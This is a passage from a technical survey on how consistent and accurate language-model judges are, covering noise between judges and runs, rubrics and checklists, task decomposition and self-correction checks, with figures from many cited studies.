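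### Differences between models, wordings and formats

A model judge that scores the same output consistently may still disagree with other judges. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, compared the variation between one judge's repeated runs with the variation between judges. GPT-4o Mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times, and then three models from different companies scored a common set of 200 outputs for each measure. For a typical output, the standard deviation was 0.04 to 0.05 between repeated runs and 0.10 to 0.22 between judges.

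The judges thus differed from one another two to four times as much as one judge differed from itself. This is a ratio of standard deviations, although Dalerci and colleagues call it a ratio of variances, and the variances differ by a factor of about five to 17. Part of the gap is level noise, since Mistral-Large-3 gave an average of 0.90 for faithfulness to the source and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.82. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, and the correlations between their rankings were only 0.43 to 0.68. When Dalerci and colleagues read the cases with the largest gaps, they found that GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link outright, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. Rerunning either judge would not show which standard is right, and this comparison had no correct scores to test the judges against.

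Ayyagari shows how such differences affect a leaderboard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the individual flips largely averaged out, and the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten reruns. Ayyagari then listed 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, based, for example, on their makers' product tiers. Twelve held in every rerun with Gemini as judge, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them. Some of the expected orderings may have been wrong, since every judge's results contradicted two of them.

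In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) varied the set-up more widely, combining 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats, scoring rules and views of the transcript to make 880 "raters". Lin applied each one to the same 189 interviews and compared the ratings with the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on which participants had rated eight of their own symptoms before the interview. A total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as a positive screen, which is not a diagnosis.

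The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in the symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. Another 15.8% arose because changing the answer format affected the models' scores by different amounts, and 8.1% because the models scored particular participants differently. In the 1979 audit of federal judges, by contrast, the case explained about twice as much of the variance in prison time as the judge's severity did. Lin's percentages depend on which raters the study used, and all the models were fairly small (up to 21 billion parameters) and answered without reasoning first. But when the study used one neutral wording, one answer format and one transcript view, the choice of model still explained three times as much variance as differences between participants.

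Lin read the model's probability for each possible answer directly instead of sampling answers, so none of this is run-to-run noise. Trivial changes had large effects. For raters that answered with letters, reversing the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" changed the share of participants flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

Two randomly chosen raters of acceptable accuracy disagreed 40% of the time about whether to flag a participant. Most of this disagreement was level noise, meaning that some raters flagged far more people than others. Lin then used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's cut-off so that it flagged about the right share of people. Disagreement on the remaining participants fell to 20%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. Consistency and accuracy improved together here, but the procedure added information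 from the known scores. It also didn't remove pattern noise, which is disagreement about which people to flag. Even when every rater had to flag the same number of people, two raters still made different decisions about 18% of participants.

Wording matters for chatbot comparisons too. Yagubyan rewrote the judging prompt with the same meaning but a different framing and step-by-step instructions, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Repeating either prompt would have reproduced that prompt's majority verdict. The rewrite is also a small procedural scaffold, so the result can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the steps. The answer format can also affect whether a verdict is usable. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, software failed to extract about 24% of Gemini's verdicts from its free text, so the main study required each judge to fill in a fixed field.

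*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a method from educational testing to separate the effects of wording from differences between the texts. It assumes that each text has a hidden quality θ, and that the chance of a score of k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge gives a score of k or more half the time, and α determines how steeply the chance of such a score rises around that point. Each wording of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but a text's quality, θ, is the same under every wording. The study varied the wording with typos, line breaks and synonyms, then applied two tests. The spread of quality among texts with the same score had to vary by less than 10% across wordings, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to come from real differences between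 texts.

On news summaries, nine of 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed both tests. On dialogues, at most two of 35 did. A judge could pass without being accurate, because the model estimates θ from the judge's own scores. If a judge consistently rewards length, θ will partly measure length, and the judge could pass easily. The study therefore treats agreement with human ratings as a separate step, to be tried only on judges that pass.

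### Noise from answers and noise from questions

Researchers often run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the totals as its margin of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why this can be far too small. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from using one set of questions when another, equally good set would have been easier or harder for the model. Their variances correspond to the variance within items and between items that Milletarì and Kundu separate. With N questions and K runs of each, the variance of the overall score is

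(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

More runs reduce only the prediction noise, while more questions reduce both kinds of noise. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model answers the same way every time. Rerunning the test would give the same scores. But with a different 100 questions, each score would typically move by about five, so the gap of two is weak evidence that one model is better.

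A procedure that makes a judge's verdicts repeatable can remove the spread between runs without reducing the uncertainty about how the judge would do on new items. The earlier judge, with 60 items at p = 0.8 and 40 at p = 0.3, had a prediction variance of 0.18 and a data variance of 0.06. Measured once on 100 items, its accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and averaging ten runs reduces this to 2.8. If a procedure makes the judge always return its usual verdict on each item, all of the variance is data variance, and the standard error is 4.9 points however many runs are averaged.

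Wang found a similar pattern in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang tested models on questions with correct answers, not as judges, so the balance may differ for judging. But even if lowering the temperature makes reruns agree, it does not necessarily make a comparison more trustworthy.

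Comparing two models on the same questions helps more, because similar models tend to find the same questions hard and part of the data noise cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between typical models must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if the comparison ignores this overlap. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers to each lowers the threshold to between two and four points. On Ayyagari's leaderboards, with Gemini as judge, between four and six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to show which model was better. Ayyagari attributes this to the limited set of prompts. Rerunning the judge alone would not fix it, because even a perfectly repeatable judge would have the same problem.

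### Steady judges that are wrong

Norman and colleagues tested 16 of their judges for test-retest reliability and for position bias, a preference for the response in a particular position. They showed each pair of MT-Bench responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose each position equally often. Two judges had a reliability above 0.95 and a strong bias. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, so, ties aside, it favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

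Rerunning the same prompt can't reveal this kind of bias, because the responses are in the same places each time. A judge that always chose the response on the left would agree with itself perfectly. The bias also limits accuracy. Suppose the judge favours the left and must choose one response, and the better response is on the left half the time. Let a be its accuracy when the better response is on the left and b its accuracy when it is on the right. The judge then chooses the left with probability (a + 1 − b)/2. If that probability is 0.692, a − b is 0.384, and overall accuracy, (a + b)/2, equals a − 0.192. Since a can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed about 81%, however many times the judge repeats each verdict.

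JudgeBench, which Norman and colleagues also used, labels answers by objective correctness instead of human preference. Qwen 3 8B matched these labels on 64.5% of items, with a kappa of 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable than Qwen on MT-Bench (0.977 against 0.992) but matched 96.4% of the JudgeBench labels, with a kappa of 0.84. When judges are this close to perfectly repeatable, repeatability is a poor guide to which is more accurate. The choice of reference labels also matters, since kappa across all 21 judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

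Only two of the 16 judges were both this steady and this biased, and Norman and colleagues had switched off built-in reasoning where models had it. Position bias is also fairly easy to find by swapping the responses, but other steady errors are harder to notice. In Ono Filho (2026), *Interrupting the Loop*, a model wrote long streams of text while the experimenter inserted a new opening sentence every few hundred tokens. A judge scored each short window of the text five times for surprise and for how well it connected distant ideas, and Ono Filho took the median.

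When the inserted sentences came from a fixed rotation of four, the model often copied passages it had written earlier. The judge scored these copies as surprising and gave them even higher scores for making good connections. In one condition, 62% of the windows were copied from text further back than the 600 tokens of earlier text that the judge could see. All five calls to the judge lacked the same information, so taking the median could not correct the mistake. Showing the judge more of the text, or checking for copies with ordinary software, could correct it.

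Stability is still some evidence of accuracy. Lin measured each rater's accuracy by how well it ranked people who screened positive above those who did not. Across raters, accuracy correlated at 0.76 with agreement between two simulated runs at temperature 1, and at 0.71 with agreement across different instructions. This fits the attenuation formula, because scores that are mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. Internal consistency, meaning how closely a rater's eight symptom scores relate to one another, correlated with accuracy at only 0.02. Lin's explanation is that a model can base all eight scores on one overall impression, which makes them consistent whether or not the impression is right.

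Lin also tried using stability to choose a rater without labels. For each of the 11 models, Lin picked the set-up whose scores changed least when the instructions changed. In a new set of 86 interviews, this set-up was more accurate than the model's median set-up for nine models. It was more accurate for only five models when compared with a plain default that used the questionnaire's own wording and answers given as digits.

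## Do rubrics and checklists make model judges more consistent, more accurate or both?

A model judge that rates fluency from 1 to 5 has to decide for itself what counts as fluency, and where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, replaced such ratings with lists of yes-or-no questions. The judges then agreed much more with one another and somewhat more with people. (Other work from 2024 found that highly detailed instructions helped model judges only a little, but that was several generations of models ago.)

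### From criterion to score

The method has six steps:

1. People choose the qualities to judge and divide each into narrower ones. For news summaries, fluency becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. They write yes-or-no questions for the narrower qualities, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. A yes always means better text.
3. GPT-4o adds more questions. Some look at the quality from another angle (are all the sentences complete?) and some are more specific (are proper nouns spelled correctly?).
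4. GPT-4o removes questions that repeat others, belong under a different quality or count a fault as a yes.
5. The judge answers the remaining questions, about 25 for each quality, with several in one prompt.
6. The score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

The last step is a mechanical combination with equal weights, and the judge never gives an overall verdict.

Lee and colleagues tried this with 12 judges, from small open-weight models to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The judges scored news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chatbot replies from the Topical-Chat dataset, both with human ratings. They mainly compared it with G-Eval, an earlier method in which the judge reads a criterion and some evaluation steps, then returns a score from 1 to 5. In the table, Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters, and the last two rows are calculated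 from the results for each judge.

| G-Eval → CheckEval | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the 12 judges, alpha | 0.09 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.45 |
| Agreement among the 12 judges, Fleiss' kappa | 0.19 → 0.48 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Average correlation with human ratings | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| Spread of that correlation across judges (standard deviation) | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.07 |

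The paper's main result is that agreement rose by 0.45. This seems to be the average rise in alpha over groups of similar models, since alpha rose by 0.39 among all 12 judges. The paper also reports a lower variance, meaning that the spread in the last row is smaller and the choice of judge matters less with the checklist. This variance doesn't measure run-to-run noise, because each judge ran only once on each text, at temperature zero. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a checklist makes one judge's repeated scores more alike.

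### What the judges agree about

The rise in agreement is hard to interpret because G-Eval's judges have to match on a five-point score, whereas CheckEval's agreement appears to be calculated on individual yes-or-no answers. Lee and colleagues report a further test in which the answer format did not explain the whole gain. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the statistic. For chatbot replies, it is 0.39 by alpha and 0.11 by kappa.

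Questions also differ in how often the answer is yes, which can produce agreement that has nothing to do with the texts. Suppose two judges answer at random, saying yes 95% of the time on one question and 5% of the time on another. They agree on 90.5% of answers. If an analyst pools the two questions, half of all the answers are yes, so the expected chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. If the analyst calculates kappa separately for each question, it is zero, because the judges agree about which texts pass no more often than chance would predict.

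*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict four model judges' verdicts on medical answers from the words of the rubric, without seeing the answers. The classifiers did better than always guessing the most common verdict. The judges may not be at fault, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, but agreement pooled over many criteria can look better than agreement about any one of them.

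The correlation with human ratings is easier to interpret. On summaries, most of the gain came from judges that had done badly with G-Eval. Mistral Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45 and GPT-4o's from 0.32 to 0.50, while the four judges that had done best with G-Eval gained between 0.01 and 0.04. On chatbot replies, Mistral Small's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

The procedure may not explain all of this, because CheckEval also gives the judge information about the standard it is applying. The people who wrote the original questions worked from the benchmark's own definitions, and the average correlation on summaries was already 0.46 without GPT-4o's additional questions. When Lee and colleagues relied on a model to choose the narrower qualities, it often confused qualities that the benchmark separates, such as coherence and fluency.

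A checklist can also change what a judge measures. When people filled in the checklist for 20 summaries, their scores correlated 0.69 with the original human ratings. Three large models' checklist scores correlated 0.72 to 0.73 with the people's checklist scores. This suggests that the models apply the list much as people do, though 20 summaries are too few for a precise estimate.

### Clearer wording without human labels

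If judges disagree because a rubric is vague, their disagreements should show which clauses to rewrite. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five recent judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split each rubric into clauses and had the judges apply every clause to a development set. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote only the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, sometimes adding examples, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

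On news summaries, agreement between the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646 after the editing model rewrote the disputed clauses. It was 0.572 when the model rewrote the control clauses instead, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten. The panel's agreement with expert ratings (Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings) did not change detectably, going from 0.501 to 0.494. On medical answers and chatbot replies, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. The medical test was weak because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the items.

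Han and Kim's explanation is that the editing model has to choose one reading of an ambiguous clause without information about which reading the experts meant. For example, some judges might take "relevant" to mean that a summary includes every main point, while others take it to mean that the summary includes only main points. Choosing either reading will make the judges agree, but the experts may have meant the other one.

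This is probably part of the reason, but a gain in accuracy would also have been hard to see. Averaging five judges had already removed most of their disagreement. If alpha stands for the reliability of one judge, the average of m judges has a reliability of

mα / (1 + (m − 1)α)

which is 0.87 before the rewrite and 0.90 after it. By the attenuation formula, that would raise the agreement with experts from 0.501 to only about 0.51. (This is rough, because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations.) The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so the experiment can't rule out the small gain that less noise would bring. It does count against a large one.

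Greater agreement between judges also did not always come with greater agreement between runs of the same judge. Han and Kim scored some of the summaries three times. After the rewrite, two runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave different scores 5.1% of the time, down from 10.2%, and GPT-6 Luna also became more consistent. But the figure rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A team that uses one judge could therefore get noisier scores from a rubric that improves a panel's consensus.

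Han and Kim also tested the same rubric rearranged as a list of clauses, without rewording it. On summaries, alpha fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. Agreement with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, which could be due to chance.

### Clearer wording guided by human answers

Human answers can supply what Han and Kim's editing model lacked. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) started with a checklist that experts had written for other experts. Its 21 yes-or-no items cover how well an article reports statistical analyses that group people by how they change over time. Five models answered the items for 38 articles on post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already assessed.

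On the worst item, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would match about half the time, so the models must have been applying a different rule from the experts fairly consistently, and rerunning them would not have helped.

Van der Kuil and colleagues looked for patterns in the disagreements, consulted eight experts and revised the checklist. They replaced vague terms with things a reader can observe, split items that asked two questions at once, removed "if so" follow-ups, and limited the items to what an article can reasonably be expected to state. They report that the revision raised both raw and chance-corrected agreement with the experts.

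This is good evidence that wording can affect accuracy, with two reservations. First, they compared the old and new wordings on the same articles whose disagreements had guided the revision, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other articles. They also applied the new version to articles on delinquency and school achievement, but they had tested the old version only on the first topic, so those articles can't show whether the revision helped. Second, the experts answered the old wording, and an item that asks for something more explicit may be a different and easier question.

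*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar gain in labelling TikTok comments about immigration. With a single overall question, the model tended to label a comment as anti-immigrant whenever it combined immigration-related words with a negative tone. Splitting the question in two made the model judge these separately, and it no longer mislabelled comments that criticised a policy or worried about the economy. Average agreement with human labels rose from 74% to 79% across 22 groups of similar comments. The researchers had first split the question for their human annotators, who had agreed poorly on the single version (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). So the new prompt may have helped partly by giving the model the question the annotators had answered.

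### Splitting the task, with a fair baseline

Many methods that split a judgment into parts also bring in new information. *Thomson* (2026), a report on language models for professional work, uses a judging method that draws separate criteria for each question from that question's reference answer. This method came much closer to the judgments of human experts than a judge simply asked to score the answer. *SESSE* (2026) builds its questions from cases in which the judge disagreed with existing labels. Either method might work well in practice, but to show that any improvement came from the splitting, a researcher would have to give the plain judge the same reference answers or labelled cases.

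Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, ran a comparison of this kind. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as fully, partly or not supported by the reference. All judges had the same inputs in the same layout, with equally detailed instructions, but they differed in whether they had to split the candidate, the reference, both or neither into separate claims. The judge that split neither used a holistic rubric. The table gives accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers each. In this test, half of the candidates left out half of the reference.

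| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims made the judges worse because the list doesn't include claims the answer is missing. A judge can confirm every claim on the list and still pass an incomplete answer, and GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of incomplete answers this way. Splitting the reference answer puts the missing claims on the list, and GPT-4.1 then recognised 87%. When the wrong candidates were common misconceptions instead, splitting the candidate beat the holistic rubric by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

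The baseline was not perfectly matched, since the holistic rubric mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the candidate did not. Zhang tried other wordings on a smaller sample, and the holistic versions still did better. A larger problem is that Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the reference in half, so a judge that goes through the reference claim by claim performs almost exactly the check that defines the label. On 60 items that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting the candidate did better than the holistic rubric. The experiment therefore shows that steps can greatly raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether they fit the standard. It did not test whether repeated runs agreed.

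Breaking a judgment into steps works best when the standard is already a set of rules. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026), models judged questions such as whether a statement is hearsay and whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Breaking the rule into its parts gave an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 79.8%, compared with 75.2% when the model saw a few worked examples instead. Nine of the 11 models improved, but the gain was uneven even among strong models. On trial eligibility, o3 rose from 64.0% to 75.9%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 81.0% to 76.7%. The method was unsuitable for diagnosing respiratory infections, where the boundary between cases can't be written as rules.

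*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) comes close to testing the steps alone. Model judges often rule that a claim is true or false even when the evidence is mixed and their instructions let them say that it is. The paper had four judges list the evidence for and against each claim, then decide in a fresh context with the same evidence, the same instructions and their own list. This corrected between 42% and 55% of the overconfident verdicts. For the strongest judge, though, most of the apparent gain came from a greater reluctance to call any claim true or false, even when all the evidence pointed one way, and not from a better ability to tell mixed evidence from one-sided evidence.

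### Using a checklist only for close calls

A checklist might help on hard cases and get in the way on easy ones. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only where the judge's own votes conflicted. They ran eight judges ten times on each item. For pairs of answers, they measured conflict by counting the votes for the less popular answer, so a 7–3 split scored 3. If the score reached a chosen threshold, the verdict with the checklist replaced the verdict without it. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, following six different sets of instructions.

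In the earlier model of right-or-wrong verdicts, a 5–5 split suggests that p is near one half, so a checklist can do little harm on that item and may help a lot. But the policy never applies the checklist to items that the judge gets wrong ten times out of ten, where a new procedure would be most useful.

On 885 pairs of answers, using checklists selectively was often more accurate than always or never using them. The differences were statistically significant in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Never using a checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges, so checklists seemed to make these comparisons more accurate. No type of checklist was best for every judge.

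When the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference, and for half of the judges a basic checklist gave the lowest agreement with people. This result is less informative than the one for pairs because there were only 250 answers, and the human raters' scores correlated with each other at just 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items that didn't help predict the human scores closely resembled criteria that people had written. The raters may not have applied their own criteria consistently. If so, a judge that did apply them consistently wouldn't necessarily agree more with the raters' scores.

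### Does the verdict follow from the rubric?

A rubric followed by a free verdict can only guide the judge if the verdict depends on the ratings. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 user prompts. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same response. The test has three steps:

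1. Treat the overall verdict as the thing to predict, on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts it from the five ratings. Fit another that also includes their squares and products, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way.
3. Take the share of variance that the better regression explains. The rest is variation in the verdict that the judge's own ratings can't account for.

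This is Goldberg's method, applied to ratings that the judge has just produced. No human labels are involved.

| Judge | Share of verdict variance not explained by the ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

The linear regression alone explained 70% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and as little as 7% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. In the lens model, these are equivalent to consistencies (R_s) of about 0.84 and 0.26, compared with 0.77 for Goldberg's typical psychologist. The models are older, but the range shows that judges given the same rubric can differ widely in how much they use it.

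Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five ratings were close to one rating repeated five times. That looks like a strong halo effect, although good answers may also tend to be good in several ways.

Unexplained variance can reflect valid judgment as well as error. The judge had instructions to consider how much each criterion should count in the domain at hand, and a single regression can't capture weights that change from a coding question to a request for a poem. The judge might also have noticed something valid that the rubric left out. Feuer and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with trusted labels, so their results can't show whether a formula based on the ratings would have been more accurate than the judge's own verdict.

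At least some mismatches between a judge's reasons and its verdict are simply errors. In preliminary checks, Han and Kim gave judges a criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer did ask such questions and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met. Software that computed the final mark from the judge's separate findings would have avoided this mistake.

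### Consistency and accuracy side by side

In this table, a dash means that no measurement is known. Changes in accuracy are changes in agreement with human or constructed labels.

| Study and procedure | Agreement between judges | Agreement between runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: yes-or-no questions instead of a 1–5 rating | Alpha up 0.39 on both sets of texts | – | Correlation up 0.08 and 0.07 |
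| Han and Kim: disputed clauses rewritten, summaries | Alpha up 0.069 | Better for three judges, worse for two | No detectable change (−0.007) |
| Han and Kim: the same, medical answers | No detectable change (−0.012) | Little change for most judges | No significant change (−0.023) |
| Han and Kim: the same, chatbot replies | No significant change (+0.027) | Little change for most judges | No detectable change (+0.005) |
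| Van der Kuil and colleagues: expert checklist reworded | – | – | Up |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*: one question split in two | – | – | Up 5 points |
| Zhang: candidate split into claims, ASQA | – | – | Down 7 to 16 points |
| Zhang: reference split into claims, ASQA | – | – | Up 13 to 21 points |
| *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*: rule split into parts | – | – | F1 up 4.6 points |
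| *Cherry-pick Override*: evidence listed before the verdict | – | – | About half of overconfident verdicts corrected, with new errors elsewhere |
| Furuhashi and colleagues: checklist only for split votes | – | – | Pairs: significant differences in 20 of 48 cases; single scores: none |
| Feuer and colleagues: verdicts predicted from rubric ratings | – | – | – |

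## Do required checking steps correct a model's errors?

Suppose a model gives an essay 62 and the prompt then tells it to check the mark. The check has four parts:

1. The model gives a first answer.
2. It searches that answer for errors.
3. It decides whether to keep the answer or revise it.
4. If it revises, it produces a new answer.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) makes a similar division, treating detection, location and correction of an error as separate abilities.

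A model may flag a score of 62 as too low without identifying the unfair comment, or it may change a mark that was right.

The losses multiply. If the search finds 60% of wrong answers and the revision repairs half of those, the check corrects 30% of the errors. If the search also raises a false alarm on 10% of right answers and the revision spoils half of those, the check ruins 5% of the right answers. Whether accuracy rises then depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change as

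change in accuracy = (1 − a) × R − a × H

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the check turns right, and H is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. With R = 0.30 and H = 0.05, a model that starts at 60% gains nine points, and a model that starts at 90% loses one and a half. The check breaks even when a equals R/(R + H), which is about 86% here.

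### When checking helps, harms or does nothing

Tianzhu Zhang compared first and revised answers from 29 open-weight models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In both studies, the models reread their own answers without outside help. The last two columns give shares of all answers.

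| Model and task | Accuracy before → after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% → 43.0% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.3% → 88.2% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
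| OLMo 3 7B, school mathematics | 40.4% → 40.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two Llama models each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19% of its right answers and the larger one only 5%, yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 points and the larger model's fell 1.1. This happened because the larger model had few errors to repair and many right answers to lose. As models improve, a check therefore has to spoil a smaller share of right answers to avoid lowering accuracy. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a check that repairs 35% of errors has to spoil fewer than 2% of right answers.

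Models can also behave very differently even when their accuracy barely changes. Claude Haiku 4.5's check on the multiple-choice puzzles changed whether the answer was right in 26% of cases, but the corrections and new errors cancelled out, while OLMo's check changed nothing. The procedure required a decision to keep or change each answer, and the software kept the first answer unless the model's response clearly called for a change.

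Even when accuracy rises after a check, the gain doesn't prove that the model can recognise its errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model also changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because 89% of its first answers were wrong, guessing again would mostly have replaced wrong answers.

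### Rereading without new evidence

The best-known result on this subject comes from older models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models to review their answers and try again. Accuracy fell for every model on both main benchmarks. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model from revising anything that was already right. The models could correct some errors but couldn't reliably identify which answers were wrong.

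The title's claim no longer holds in general. Rereading lowered accuracy in 39 of Tianzhu Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task, which is fewer than half. Stav and colleagues found that rereading helped on every benchmark when they pooled their five models, though not for every model separately.

How much rereading helps seems to depend largely on how easily the model can check an answer. The largest gains came on logic formulas, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula piece by piece. On this task rereading removed 66% of errors on average, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easily someone could verify answers to each type of puzzle in a larger reasoning benchmark, and these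 ratings correlated with the gain from rereading at 0.65. Recommending a film, which rated low for both verifiability and reasoning, was among the tasks where rereading did little or made things worse. Marking an essay for style is probably more like recommending a film than solving a logic formula.

The instruction also affects how readily a model revises. Tianzhu Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider the same first answers to yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least. Wordings that pushed harder for a change led to additional revisions, and more of these made a right answer wrong than made a wrong answer right. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when told to reconsider, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

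Some apparent corrections may only make up for a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues re-examined a published result in which self-correction raised a model's score on a constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. The later prompts contained clearer instructions than the first one. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it. Llama 3.1 8B's 17.4% on school mathematics is also suspiciously low for a model of its size, so its large gain may have a similar cause.

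### How strong does a check have to be?

A check that overturns an answer needs better evidence than the answer had. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) worked out how much better that evidence must be in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. Three small models answered mathematics problems four times each. When a model's four answers disagreed, a checker examined the different solutions and could replace the majority answer.

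The checker had to follow a strict procedural scaffold. For each solution, it named the strategy, quoted every fact from the problem that the strategy relied on, and marked whether the solution used each fact correctly and whether each condition for the strategy held. It then gave a verdict. Software accepted the solution only if the verdict was positive and none of the marks showed a fault.

Let Λ be how many times more often the checker approves a right answer than a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, replacing the majority answer with an approved minority answer makes sense only if

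Λ > odds that the majority answer is right / odds that the minority answer is right

On a set of trial problems, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5), and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11). To overturn a three-to-one majority, Λ therefore had to exceed the ratio of these odds, about 32. Λ was 1.6 when the small models checked their own solutions to school mathematics problems, and 47.5 when a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked them.

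With the same form and rule, self-checking lowered accuracy by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points on three sets of problems, though the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance. The larger checker raised accuracy on the same sets by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points.

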